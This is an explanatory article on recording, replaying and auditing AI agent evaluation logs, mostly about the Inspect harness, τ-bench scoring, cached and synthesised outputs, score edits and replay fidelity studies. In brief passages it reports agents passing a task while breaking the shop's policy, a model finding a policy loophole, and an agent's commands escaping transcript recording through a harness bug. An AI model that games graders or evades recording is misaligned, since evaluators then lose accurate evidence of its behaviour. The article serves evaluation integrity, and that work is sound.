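# Recording, replaying and auditing live AI evaluation runs

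## What a live evaluation run is and what can stand in for it

An evaluation of an AI system is a test in which software gives the system an input and grades what it produces. The simplest kind has one prompt, one response and one grade. Many current evaluations test agents, which are language models that work in a loop. An agent calls tools such as a search function or a code interpreter, reads what they return and chooses its next step, sometimes over thousands of steps. Evaluators usually publish the result as a score, often the share of tasks the agent solved.

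The evidence for such a score is the record of what the model received, produced and did. A raw transcript is the unsummarised record of one attempt at a task, with the instructions, model outputs, tool calls, tool results and errors in order. An evaluation log is the file that holds all of a run's transcripts, settings, scores and metadata. In a live run, the software calls the named model during the run and scores the new outputs. The text in a log may instead come from a store of earlier responses, or someone may have written it as a stand-in or changed it after the run. Any of these can look the same in the file as live output.

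### The parts of a run

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent evaluation into a benchmark (the tasks and their solutions), at least one language model, a scaffold that turns the model into an agent, and a harness that connects them. It also helps to treat the environment in which the agent acts and the grader that judges the result as separate parts.

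| Part | What it does | What it leaves in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Sets the goal and the test for success | Instructions, constraints, expected answer |
| Model | Produces text and requests tool calls | Each output, with its reasoning where the setup exposes it |
| Scaffold | Supplies the prompts, tools and control loop | System prompt, tool list, stop conditions, inserted messages |
| Environment | Holds the files, database or websites the agent acts on | Tool results, error messages, final state |
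| Grader | Judges the result against the test for success | Its input, rubric and decision |
| Harness | Runs the tasks, calls the model, records and scores the attempts | Settings, timestamps, token counts, the log itself |

Terminology varies between sources. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls an attempt a "trial" and gives "trace" and "trajectory" as other names for the transcript. The parts also overlap. An agent's instructions come partly from the benchmark, partly from the scaffold and partly from the model's provider, so it can take some effort to work out exactly what the agent saw. A language model acting as judge may give different verdicts on the same answer, and a strict matching rule may reject a correct one, so Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision.

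The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has described the order of messages in its own cybersecurity agent. The model first receives a system message with its role and context, then a user message with the task. It replies with an assistant message that may contain hidden reasoning, visible commentary and a tool call. The tool's output follows, and the loop repeats until the agent submits the right answer or reaches a limit. At each step the model receives the earlier messages again, but not its earlier reasoning. If the model writes no tool call, the scaffold inserts a user message urging it to continue, so a "user" message in a transcript may not come from a user.

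### One attempt, from instruction to score

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of customer-service conversations. It includes a fictional shop with a database of 1,000 orders, a written policy and fifteen tools, seven of which can change the database. The model being tested talks with a customer played by a second language model. In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save.

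The agent does not see that instruction. It has the policy and the tools, and it learns what Mei wants from her messages. It looks up her order with read-only tools, and the harness adds each call and result to the transcript. The policy allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, so the agent has to tell her that she must choose and give her the two sums, 54.04 for the return and 41.64 for the exchange. Mei chooses the return. The agent calls the return function with the order number, the item number and her payment method, and the function changes the database. The simulated customer then sends a stop marker, which ends the attempt.

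The score is the product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one. The second is 1 if the agent's messages to Mei contain both the strings "54.04" and "41.64". An agent that returns the bottle but never mentions 41.64 therefore scores 0.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 1 does not guarantee good conduct. An agent that issues the return without asking Mei to confirm breaks the shop's policy and still passes, and only the transcript shows the violation. The transcript alone can also be insufficient. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent ends by writing that it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the database holds a reservation. A full record of an attempt therefore needs both the transcript and the final state.

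### An example with 250 transcripts

Repeated attempts at Mei's task start from the same instruction and database, and the database functions always behave the same way. But the wording of the agent and the simulated customer varies, and an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time. Evaluators therefore often run each task several times.

The constructed example used from here on has 50 tasks, the same number as τ-bench's airline set, and five attempts at each, so a complete log holds 250 transcripts. Suppose the agent solves 20 tasks in all five attempts, 15 in four, 10 in two, and 5 in none. It then succeeds in 180 of 250 attempts, or 72%.

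Yao and colleagues proposed a stricter measure for work that demands consistency, pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at a task. If there are *T* tasks, and the agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at task *i*, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \binom{c_i}{k} \Big/ \binom{n_i}{k}$$

With five attempts per task and *k* = 5, each term is 1 if all five succeeded and 0 otherwise. So pass^5 is simply the share of tasks that the agent solved in all five attempts, here 20 out of 50, or 40%. (The similar-looking pass@5 counts tasks solved at least once, which gives 90%.)

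This makes pass^5 very sensitive to small changes in the record. Fifteen tasks had just one failed attempt. If those 15 failures, 6% of the transcripts, were successes, the average success rate would rise from 72% to 78%, and pass^5 would rise from 40% to 70%.

### Where an output can come from

An output is live if the named model produced it in response to a call made during the run recorded in the log. A rerun repeats the same evaluation with new calls, so its outputs are also live, though they may differ from the first ones.

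A replayed output is a recorded response that the software serves instead of making a new call. Inspect, UK AISI's open-source evaluation software, can replay responses from a cache, a store of earlier responses. According to UK AISI's *Caching*, Inspect returns a stored response if the model name, prompt, settings, tools and repetition number all match an earlier request. This saves time and money. It also helps people who are writing a scorer, Inspect's term for a grader, because with fixed outputs any change in the score must come from the scorer. A command described in UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* grades the outputs already in a log without running the tested model. Replay misleads readers who mistake old responses for new ones, or one response served five times for five independent attempts. Labelling replayed responses is a simple safeguard. For example, a caching component that NVIDIA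 documents sets a field called cache_hit to true whenever it returns a stored response instead of making a call.

Some logs contain outputs from different times even without a cache. If a network failure interrupts a run, Inspect can retry it. UK AISI's *Log Files* explains that the retry reuses the attempts already completed and writes a new log, so the new log holds live outputs from two occasions. Each output, as well as the file, therefore needs a record of its provenance, meaning the run, model, settings and time it came from.

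A synthesised output is text or numbers that a person, script or model made to stand in for an output that the tested model never produced. Software testers rely on these outputs. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.testing.fake_model* describes a fake model that returns scripted responses, so that developers can test safety filters without paying to use a real model. Anthropic recommends a reference solution for every task, which is a known working output that should pass all the graders; if it fails, the task or a grader is faulty. Yao and colleagues wrote expected answers for τ-bench partly by copying and editing what agents had done in trial runs. These uses aren't deceptive, but a synthesised output becomes deceptive if it appears in a table of results under the tested model's name, whether by intent or because someone left a test setting switched on.

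The last origin is an edit to an output or its score after the run. Graders have bugs, and leaving a known error uncorrected would also mislead people. Kirgis and colleagues list a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks from the evaluation group METR, that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and overly strict answer ranges in another benchmark, CORE-Bench, that led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. Other cases require judgement. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. A reviewer could reasonably change that score to a pass, as long as readers can see the change.

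Inspect has a function for editing scores that keeps the old score alongside the new one and stores the editor's name and reason. Commands in UK AISI's *inspect log* do the same when someone excludes an attempt from the results or replaces its score with that of an agent that did nothing. But Inspect also lets a user load a log, change it in any way and write it back. An edit misleads when the earlier value is lost. Even a visible edit can mislead if the editor checks only the failures for grading errors, because corrections can then only raise the score.

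### Four questions about a record

Archivists met this problem long before AI evaluators did. Millar (2004), in *Authenticity of Electronic Records*, a report for UNESCO and the International Council on Archives, counts a record as authentic if someone can prove that it is what it purports to be, and that it comes from the purported person and the purported time. The Digital Preservation Coalition adds integrity: a trustworthy record is complete and unaltered, and anyone can trace the authorised additions. For an evaluation log, these tests become four questions:

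1. Is it complete?
2. Is it unaltered?
3. Did it come from live calls at the stated time?
4. Did the named model produce it?

The four questions are only about whether the record is what its owner presents it as, and a log can do well on one and badly on another. Even if a log does well on all four, its score may still be a poor measure of ability. When AISI studied 6,390 transcripts from its cybersecurity tasks, it found that one model had refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts. The transcripts were genuine, but AISI could not conclude from them that the model lacked the skill.

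A log that nobody has altered can still mislead if it is incomplete. Analysts often drop unfinished attempts before analysis. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) did this with their own data in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, but they also checked that every pairing of model and evaluation had the same number of samples. Suppose that the team in the example skips that check and drops 15 attempts as timeouts, and that these happen to be the only failures on 15 different tasks. Every remaining transcript is exactly as the harness wrote it. The formula gives no value of pass^5 for a task with four attempts, but a careless script that counts tasks without a failure will report 70% instead of 40%. The reviewer can catch this only by knowing that the team planned 250 attempts and seeing that the log contains 235.

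Now suppose all 250 transcripts are there, but someone has regraded them with a more lenient scorer. Inspect normally adds new scores next to the old ones, but it also has an overwrite mode that removes the old ones. If that mode was used and the new scorer passes the same 15 attempts, the log is complete, the named model produced every output during the run, and pass^5 is again 70%. But the verdicts are no longer the original ones, and a reviewer with only this file cannot see what they used to be.

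A log made with caching can be complete and unaltered, with every output from the right model, and still fail the third question. Inspect by default keeps a separate cache for each repetition of the tasks, but a user can switch that off. If the simulated customer's replies also come from the cache, all five attempts at a task may then follow the same conversation to the same result. In that case, the log would hold 250 transcripts but only 50 distinct attempts, and no task could end with four successes out of five. If the team had randomly picked one of the five real attempts at each task and used five copies of it, pass^5 would have averaged 72%, the same as the plain success rate.

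A run can fail the fourth question even if nobody makes a mistake. Many model names are aliases, and AISI warns in its documentation that a name such as gpt-5.5 may point to a different version over time. Suppose the team makes three attempts at every task on Monday, the provider updates the model behind the alias on Tuesday, and the team makes the other two attempts on Wednesday. All 250 transcripts are present, unaltered and live, with correct dates, but the pass^5 figure combines attempts by two models, so it doesn't measure either one. The team could avoid this by requesting a dated version, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, although the reviewer would still have to trust that the provider served that version.

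## What evaluation software records

A reviewer can answer those four questions only from what the harness saved. Inspect is a good case to study because its developers document the log field by field. In Inspect, a "task" is the whole benchmark, a "sample" is one problem in it, and an "epoch" is one pass through all the problems. The run in the example would be one task with 50 samples and five epochs.

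### The log, field by field

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.log*, a log has a header for the whole run and one record for each attempt. The header contains the run's identifiers, creation time and status (started, success, cancelled or error). It also includes the benchmark's source file, the dataset, the model and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's wording varies. Inspect also records package versions and the git commit, which identifies a saved version of the code. If the log shows that the code had uncommitted changes, the commit doesn't fully identify what ran.

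The header also has the planned number of attempts, which is the number of problems times the number of epochs. From that total, a reviewer could tell that the 15 timeouts in the earlier example had been dropped, as long as nobody had edited the header. People can change some settings during a run, for example to raise a time limit. Inspect records each change, who made it and when, so a reviewer can see whether later attempts had more time than earlier ones.

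A sample record starts with the problem's input and the expected answer, followed by the messages, the final output, the scores, the start and end times, the token counts, any error and any limit that stopped the attempt. A field called "store" holds the final state of the data that the evaluation program kept during the attempt. It would contain the shop's database in Mei Davis's task only if the benchmark's code put it there, so a team that needs the final database should save it deliberately.

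The conversation appears both as a list of messages and in a list of events. The messages are easier to read, while the events show each step and its time. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.event* lists separate event types for model calls, tool calls, commands in the sandbox (the isolated computer where an agent works), approvals, errors, limits and scores.

In long attempts, the message list and the model events can differ. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so Inspect can shorten the conversation by removing old tool results or replacing old messages with a summary. The message list normally keeps the full history, while each model event holds the input to that call. A reviewer checking whether the agent's input still included Mei's order when it issued the refund should read the model event for that call.

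A model event also holds the available tools, the settings, the output and a mark if Inspect's cache was involved. When a second model plays the customer, the reviewer needs to know whether each call was the agent's turn or the customer's. Since October 2026, Inspect has recorded where each call was made, but it can't identify a simulated customer automatically. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.model*, developers have to mark the customer's calls as part of the environment, or Inspect counts them as the agent's turns.

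Some events keep only part of the input or output. Inspect limits a tool's output to 16,384 bytes by default, and the tool event records the output's size before and after any truncation. The event for a sandbox command keeps at most 100 lines of input and 100 lines of output.

A score contains a value, the answer that the scorer extracted, an explanation and sometimes a reason code, which can distinguish an empty reply from a wrong answer. A scorer that can't reach a verdict can mark an attempt as unscored. Inspect then keeps the attempt but leaves it out of the metrics. If this happened to 15 of the 70 failures in the example, a simple average over the scored attempts would be 180 out of 235, or 76.6%, instead of 72%. The header includes the number of unscored samples, which a reviewer should check before quoting the average.

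When an error occurs, Inspect saves the error message and the traceback, the chain of code calls that led to the failure. If it restarts a failed attempt, it keeps that attempt's error and only the events since its last model call, so most of that attempt's transcript is lost.

Inspect counts tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, for each model and each role. The main input count excludes tokens that passed through the provider's cache. Two other fields count those, so a reviewer has to add all three to get the total input. Inspect also counts reasoning tokens separately, and that count may be the only record of reasoning that the provider hides.

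### The transcript and the raw exchange

Inspect can test models from many companies, whose interfaces each use their own format for messages, tools and settings. The UK AI Security Institute's *Model APIs* describes how a component written for each company converts every request from Inspect's common format into the company's format, sends it, and converts the response back. The transcript holds the call in the common format, and the raw exchange is the request and response in the company's format.

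By default, Inspect keeps the raw exchange only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error. UK AISI says this is enough to check that the software sends and receives what its users expect, without storing every call. One option (`--log-model-api`) keeps all the exchanges, and another (`--no-log-model-api`) keeps only those that end in an error. If each of the 250 attempts makes 20 calls, the default keeps raw data for only a few of the 5,000 calls. The header records which setting was used, so a reviewer knows whether to expect the rest.

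What a team loses is the evidence of how the conversion changed the request. The UK AI Security Institute's *Reasoning* has several examples:

- GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a temperature setting, so Inspect drops it with a warning. The log's settings may then list a temperature that never reached OpenAI.
- OpenAI models before GPT-5.6 have no "max" level of reasoning effort, so Inspect sends "xhigh" instead.
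- Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons. If a user asks for no reasoning, Inspect leaves the field out and the model reasons anyway.

For some companies, Inspect also merges consecutive user messages into one. The raw request shows all of this directly. Without it, a reviewer has to reconstruct the request from the logged settings and the source code of the right Inspect version, which is possible but slow. The raw response may also contain details that the common format has no field for.

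Even the raw request and response in an Inspect log come from the evaluator's own software, so they do not prove that the response came over the network. The component that calls the model also supplies the copy that Inspect logs. A developer who adds a new provider can choose not to supply this copy, or can add a filter that removes or changes values before storage, usually to keep large images out of the file.

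### Request and response identifiers

Providers assign identifiers to requests and responses. Since version 0.3.277, released on 6 October 2026, Inspect has saved these identifiers even for calls whose raw exchange it doesn't keep. It takes the request identifier from the header of the provider's reply and stores it with the HTTP status code, which shows whether the request succeeded. If a call is retried, the log has an entry for each try. The response identifier belongs to the response that Inspect accepted.

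The identifiers let someone ask the provider about one specific call, though they contain none of the text. Baseten, a company that hosts models, lets customers search its logs page by request identifier. The search shows only the entries from that request, including which copy of the model server handled it. An outside reviewer needs help from the provider or the account holder to do this, and it works only while the provider still has the logs.

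A reviewer working alone can check for duplicate response identifiers. If two of the five attempts at Mei's task have the same identifier, at least one of them probably didn't come from a new call.

Inspect records request identifiers for Anthropic, Groq, Mistral, Amazon's Bedrock, OpenAI and services that copy OpenAI's interface. Google isn't on the list. In batch mode, which sends requests in groups instead of one by one, Inspect doesn't record request identifiers for any provider. UK AISI states that exception only for request identifiers, so a batch log may still have response identifiers. A team that expects an outside audit has some reason to avoid batch mode, or at least to keep the raw exchanges when using it.

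### How the log keeps corrections

Suppose that in one failed attempt the agent told Mei she would save "41 dollars and 64 cents". The answer was right, but the string check for "41.64" scored it 0. A reviewer uses Inspect's editing function to change the score to 1. Inspect keeps a history with the old score, the reviewer's name, the reason and the time of the edit. It also adds an event to the attempt's transcript and recalculates the metrics. The success rate rises to 181 out of 250, or 72.4%. If this was the only failure on its task, pass^5 rises from 40% to 42%.

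If an edit to a score includes new metadata, the new metadata replaces the old instead of adding to it. A grading model's written reasoning can therefore disappear from the current score, although the history still has it.

Teams also attach tags to logs, such as "needs_qa" for a log that still has to be checked by someone. Inspect keeps the original tags and adds each later change to a list of updates, again with an author and a time. The list is append-only, meaning the editing function never changes or removes old entries.

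Invalidation has a weaker audit trail. A team can mark an attempt as invalid and give its reasons, such as a broken sandbox, but the function that reverses the decision doesn't accept an author or a reason. The author field isn't strong evidence of who made the change in any of these cases, since it holds whatever name the editor typed.

### What the holder of the file can still change

The edit history protects against forgetting and honest disagreement about what happened, but not against someone who wants to hide a change. A short script can set a score to 1 and delete the history, and by default Inspect saves the changed log over the original. UK AISI warns people about opening logs from others: "Whoever wrote a log controls every field in it".

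Inspect can also write a new header without changing the sample records. This is convenient for large files, but it can leave a headline score that doesn't match the transcripts. A reviewer should therefore recalculate the score from the samples instead of copying it from the header.

Moving the log to a shared server doesn't solve the problem if the team can still write there. UK AISI notes that files in storage buckets at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, can be changed, and it recommends a unique folder name for each shared run so that nobody overwrites an earlier log. For Amazon's S3 storage, Inspect offers a conditional write, which goes ahead only if the file hasn't changed since the program last read it. This keeps two programs from accidentally overwriting each other's work, but a person can still read the latest version and then replace it. To detect such a replacement,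 a reviewer needs something the log's holder can't alter, such as an earlier copy or the latest value of a hash chain, in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before.

### The cost of keeping everything

Storage is the main argument against complete logs, because every call includes the earlier messages again. Suppose an attempt has 200 calls and each one adds a message to the history. If the log stores the whole input to every call, it holds one message for the first call, two for the second, and so on:

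$$1 + 2 + \dots + 200 = \frac{200 \times 201}{2} = 20{,}100$$

The conversation has only 200 different messages. At 2 kilobytes each, storing each one once would take 0.4 megabytes, while the repeated version would take 40.2. For 250 such attempts, the totals are about 100 megabytes and 10 gigabytes. The size of the repeated version grows with the square of the number of calls, so an attempt twice as long needs about four times the space.

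The solution is to store each message once and refer to it by position in each call. Inspect has done this since version 0.3.206, which also added a newer compression method. UK AISI reports that the two changes together made logs for typical agent benchmarks about ten times smaller, with much larger savings on longer tasks. The tenfold saving is far below the calculated 100 to 1, probably because ordinary compression had already removed some of the repetition. UK AISI also says that Inspect's binary format is typically an eighth the size of its plain-text format. The two savings can't be multiplied, because the second compares file formats rather than old logs with new ones.

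These savings lose no text, because Inspect can rebuild the full inputs when someone reads the log. But a team that turns off image storage can't recover the images from the log later. The new method also covers the raw requests, which repeat the conversation in the same way. Saving space is therefore a weaker reason than before to keep only the first few raw exchanges, at least for runs whose results a team plans to publish.

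### What a recorder on the evaluator's side cannot see

Even a complete Inspect log can hold only what the evaluator's computer sent and received. The model runs on the provider's machines, and the log does not record what happens there.

Hidden reasoning is the most obvious gap in the record. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers differ in how much of it they return. Inspect has fields for the full reasoning, a summary and a marker that the provider has withheld the text. OpenAI offers summaries, though some accounts have to verify their organisation first. A summary can be useful, but a reviewer can't tell what it leaves out. Suppose the agent offers Mei only the return, and the log shows 3,000 reasoning tokens and no text. The agent may have compared the two savings and made an arithmetic mistake, or it may have overlooked the exchange altogether,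 and the transcript would look the same. A count of zero reasoning tokens isn't necessarily a recording fault, because GPT-5.6 models may skip reasoning on prompts they treat as easy.

Part of the input can be hidden as well. Some providers will shorten a long conversation on their own servers and return the result in encrypted form. The evaluator's software sends this block, which it cannot read, back with the next request. From then on, the log doesn't show everything the model receives about the conversation. A team can avoid this by having Inspect write the summary, which is then logged as readable text.

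The provider may also put its own instructions before the evaluator's. The raw request doesn't include them because the provider adds them after receiving it. If the provider reports more input tokens than the logged messages account for, it may have added instructions, but tool definitions and formatting also raise the count.

The provider also decides which model answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* notes that DeepSeek retired the name deepseek-v4-flash and now serves a newer model, V4.1 Flash, to anyone who requests the old name. Mistral redirects requests for its retired Magistral models to other models. Providers can also change settings. DeepSeek currently runs deepseek-v4-pro at high effort when a user requests low. These changes are publicly known, but an unannounced one might leave no trace in the request or the log.

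Logs do show some model substitutions. A user can tell Inspect to try another Claude model if Anthropic's safety filter refuses a request, and the log then records which model answered. Inspect can record this only because Anthropic's reply includes the information.

### When the recorder makes mistakes

A log can also be wrong because of a bug in the harness. Vitals, a harness for the R programming language, writes logs that follow Inspect's format closely enough to open in Inspect's viewer. Its developers at tidyverse, a family of R packages, report that earlier versions dropped or approximated several things that current versions log, including the model's reasoning, the reason it stopped and the details of tool errors. Every model event in older logs also gave the maximum output length as 4,096 tokens, whatever the real setting was, according to the release notes on CRAN, the main archive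 of R packages. This is a worse problem because a plausible wrong number is harder to notice than a missing field. Harnesses that share a file format can therefore still produce logs of different quality.

Inspect has had its own problems. The UK AI Security Institute lists these fixes from October 2026 alone:

- Until version 0.3.277, if a human approver changed a tool call before it ran, the tool event didn't record the changed arguments.
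- Until version 0.3.284, the logged input or output of an earlier call could change if the agent's code later edited that message.
- Until version 0.3.286, an agent's commands could bypass the recording of the transcript.

These bugs can occur without bad intent, and an intact file can still contain the errors they cause. They are a good reason to save the harness version with every log, so that if someone later finds a recording bug, a reviewer can work out which old results it might affect.

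### What to keep

A team should keep the original log even if its analysts work from a converted copy. Docent, a tool for studying transcripts, converts each Inspect sample into a separate record. Transluce's *Inspect*, the guide to that conversion, lists messages, scores and metadata among the record's contents but doesn't mention events or raw exchanges. The database format in Meridian Labs' *Transcript API* can store events, along with the source log's identifier and location, which are worth including in any converted copy so that analysts can go back to the original.

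The list below covers what a later reviewer is likely to need. Inspect saves most of it by default. The team itself has to save the full raw exchanges, the final state of the environment and the provider's documentation, and arrange the outside copy.

| What to keep | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Planned number of attempts, with an identifier for each | Is every attempt in the log? |
| Status, error and stopping limit of each attempt | Why did this attempt end, and did anyone leave it out of the score? |
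| Benchmark version, problem input and expected answer | What did the team ask, and what counted as success? |
| Code commit, any uncommitted changes, package versions | What software ran, and which known bugs might affect the log? |
| Model name in the request and in the response, server address | Which model did the team ask for, and which one did the provider report? |
| Settings, with any changes during the run | Did all the attempts take place under the same conditions? |
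| Input and output of every model call | What did the model receive and produce? |
| All raw requests and responses | What did the evaluator's software actually send and get back? |
| Request and response identifiers, with times | Can the provider confirm that this call happened, and when? |
| Cache marks | Was this output new? |
| Tool calls and results, with the size of any cut | What did the agent do, and how much of the result is missing? |
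| Final state of the environment | Did the agent's actions have the effect it claimed? |
| Original score, grader's input and explanation, later edits | Who changed the verdict, and why? |
| Reasoning text or summary, reasoning token count | How much of the model's reasoning is hidden? |
| Provider's documentation on the day of the run | Which defaults applied where the team chose no setting? |
| A copy of the log that the team cannot change | Has anyone altered the record since the run? |

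## Replayed responses and what they can test

A team can test a grader or a tool by feeding the recorded responses back into the software. This gives no new evidence about the model, because the software doesn't call the model during a replay.

### How record-and-replay works

Programmers have long used record-and-replay to debug ordinary software. A program that gets the same inputs usually does the same thing, so a recorder only has to save values that can change between runs, such as network replies, the time and random numbers. During replay, the replay tool supplies the saved values at the same points, and the program recomputes everything else.

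Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, apply this to agents. Their tool, also called Chronicle, records at "boundaries", the points where an agent calls a model, calls a tool or decides which step comes next. In Mei Davis's task it would work like this:

1. The developer marks the boundaries in the code, which are the calls to the agent's model, the simulated customer and the shop's tools.
2. During the live run, Chronicle saves the input and output at each boundary, along with details such as the model version and settings. It numbers the calls by name, so the third call to the agent's model is agent[3].
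3. During the replay, when the program reaches that call again, Chronicle returns the saved output of agent[3] instead of calling the model.
4. If the program makes more or fewer calls under a name than the record holds, Chronicle stops with an error.

The last check only counts calls, so it misses when two calls with different names swap places. Chronicle also can't replay calls the developer forgot to mark, so an unmarked call to an outside service runs live. A marked tool that reads a clock or a database may depend on more than its recorded input.

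### Why a rerun seldom repeats itself

The answers in a rerun usually differ from the first ones, and some of the variation is deliberate. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which in theory gives the same text every time.

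In practice it often doesn't, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and the second 0.4 disappears in the same way. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds that to 101. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) credits the company Thinking Machines Lab with identifying this as a primary reason hosted models' answers vary. A tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

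The effect is largest when no token is clearly the most likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several kinds of chip and with several batch sizes. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly changed, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 changed significantly. Engineers can remove such differences with specially written code, though this has drawbacks. But a team that calls a hosted model rarely has that option. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the hardware is often outside users' control and can change with availability.

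Providers can also update the model behind a name between two runs, and a tool that reads live data may return something new.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured how much answers vary when identical prompts are repeated at a temperature of zero. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time, and llama3.1-8b, a small open model, did so less than a tenth of the time.

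Repeated agent runs can diverge more, since each step depends on the ones before. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 recorded attempts at two synthetic office tasks with 50 cases each. In one task, the agent reviews a transaction alert and chooses to escalate, dismiss or investigate it. Google's Gemini Flash, with a requested temperature of zero, made the same decision in all three attempts on 68% of the cases. Running a model locally didn't always make its decisions consistent. Qwen 2.5 7B repeated its decision in all eight attempts on every case, but GPT-OSS 20B did so on only 86%.

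These percentages depend on the number of attempts. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the chance that *k* attempts all agree is

$$0.9^k + 0.1^k$$

which is 73% for three attempts and 43% for eight. The hosted models had three attempts per case and the local ones eight, so the hosted models had the easier test.

The result also depends on what the reviewer compares. In the second task, which deals with faults in financial data, Claude Sonnet 4 repeated its decision in 84% of the cases but used the same sequence of tools in only 26%. In one case, all three attempts ended with the decision "quarantine", but the model called the tool that escalates the problem to a human only in the first. A repeated "quarantine" also may not mean that the model made the same decision each time, because the software recorded "quarantine" whenever it couldn't find a valid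 decision in the model's answer, and the log doesn't show when that happened.

Khatchadourian's protocol for such comparisons, the Determinism-Faithfulness Assurance Harness, distinguishes a live rerun from a controlled replay. In a live rerun, the agent calls its tools again, so a changed result may come from the agent or from the tools. In a controlled replay, the experimenter fixes the tools' data or responses. If the model is running live during the replay, it may make a tool call that has no recorded response, so the experimenter needs a rule for handling such calls as well as the recorded responses.

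Under the protocol, the team should also state what it holds fixed, give every attempt its own identifier, and decide in advance whether to compare decisions, tool names, their order, their arguments or their results. The paper is a preprint, and some of its own logs were incomplete. The software had rewritten them and left the lists of tool results empty, so Khatchadourian couldn't use those logs to check whether the evidence supported the agent's statements.

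### Testing a fix against a recorded failure

Because of this variation, a rerun is a poor way to test a bug fix. If the agent doesn't repeat the mistake, the fix may have worked or the agent may just have behaved differently. Replaying the whole run doesn't test the fix, because the new code never runs.

Chronicle replays some boundaries and runs the others live, which Chawla and Koul call cut-point replay. They tested it on six recorded failures. In one, a model asked to make a trade of about $1,000 sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The fix caps the size of an order. To test it, Chronicle replays the model's first response, which contains the mistaken order, and then runs the order tool and the model's next step live. The test passes if the cap blocks the order.

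For each failure, Chawla and Koul tried the faulty code, the fixed code and a version with a harmless edit. The cut-point tests failed the faulty code and passed the other two in all six cases. Tests that instead replayed every boundary, including the tool, failed all three versions every time because they always returned the recorded bad result.

They then automatically made 192 small changes to the fixed tools, such as replacing > with ≥, and counted how often a test's verdict changed. The cut-point tests caught 51 of the changes and the fully replayed tests caught none. Of the 141 changes that the cut-point tests missed, 110 either affected code that the recorded input never reached or made no difference to the decision on that input. The other 31 altered details that the tests are designed not to check, such as a status label. None of the missed changes let the recorded bad action through.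 However, each recording supplies only one input, so a fix that passes may fail on another customer's input.

A test that never runs a tool can't find faults in it, but it still produces a definite verdict, even though that verdict doesn't depend on the tool's code. In Mei's task, a team that wants to check a new version of the return function should replay the agent's messages and run the function live. If the team also replays the function's old result, the test checks only that old result.

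The study is an unreviewed preprint, and its authors wrote the failures, fixes and tests together. They also used fixed stand-ins for the models. All 20 repetitions of the full replay were identical, which shows that the replay mechanism works but not how Chronicle handles recordings from a real provider. The study also does not measure how often a model would place the mistaken order.

### Rebuilding the environment

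A team may want to replay an agent's actions in a fresh copy of the environment, for instance to inspect the environment's state just before a mistake. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, studied how well this works in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps. They took all 71 failures from a set of 147 old attempts by GPT-4o. They reran the recorded code, without calling a model, twice under each of two sets of conditions, for a total of 284 replays.

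The first set of conditions used the benchmark's declared settings, as far as Liu and Lu could reconstruct them, including the seed that starts the random-number generator. For the second, they also reset the generator to that seed before every step. They accepted a case only if the printed outputs, database changes and test results matched the original in both replays. Of the 71 cases, 42 met this standard under the declared settings and 68 met it with the resets.

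Most of the difference came from logging in. AppWorld gives the agent a token, a string that proves it has logged in, and picks the token's expiry time partly at random. Of the 30 attempts with at least two logins, 1 passed under the declared settings and 27 passed with the resets. All 41 attempts with at most one login passed under both conditions.

| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset before each step |
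|---|---|---|
| Printed outputs, database changes and test results | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test results | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test results only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most of the rejected replays reached the right final state and only printed a different token on the way. The remaining gap of four cases was real, because the databases held different data. A team that only wants to regrade the old attempts could accept all but one of them under either set of conditions. If the team wants a live agent to continue from the middle of an attempt, it needs a stricter match, because the agent might react to a changed output.

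Even the strictest of these checks missed a difference in one attempt, which had 65 steps and 20 logins and passed under both sets of conditions. The logins produced 20 different tokens under the declared settings, but the same token every time with the resets. The checks couldn't detect this because the program had printed only the first token. Liu and Lu then added the same few lines to the end of both replays, which logged out with the current token and then tried to add to a playlist with the first one. Under the declared settings, the first token still worked and the playlist got a new entry. With the resets, the logout had cancelled that token too, so the app rejected the request.

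Liu and Lu are independent researchers, and their paper is also an unreviewed preprint. Its main test covers one old version of one benchmark. A smaller check of 12 attempts on another benchmark, BFCL, found no mismatches. The paper shows that "the replay matched" means little unless the team says what it compared, but it doesn't show how common such hidden differences are.

### What each replay mode guarantees

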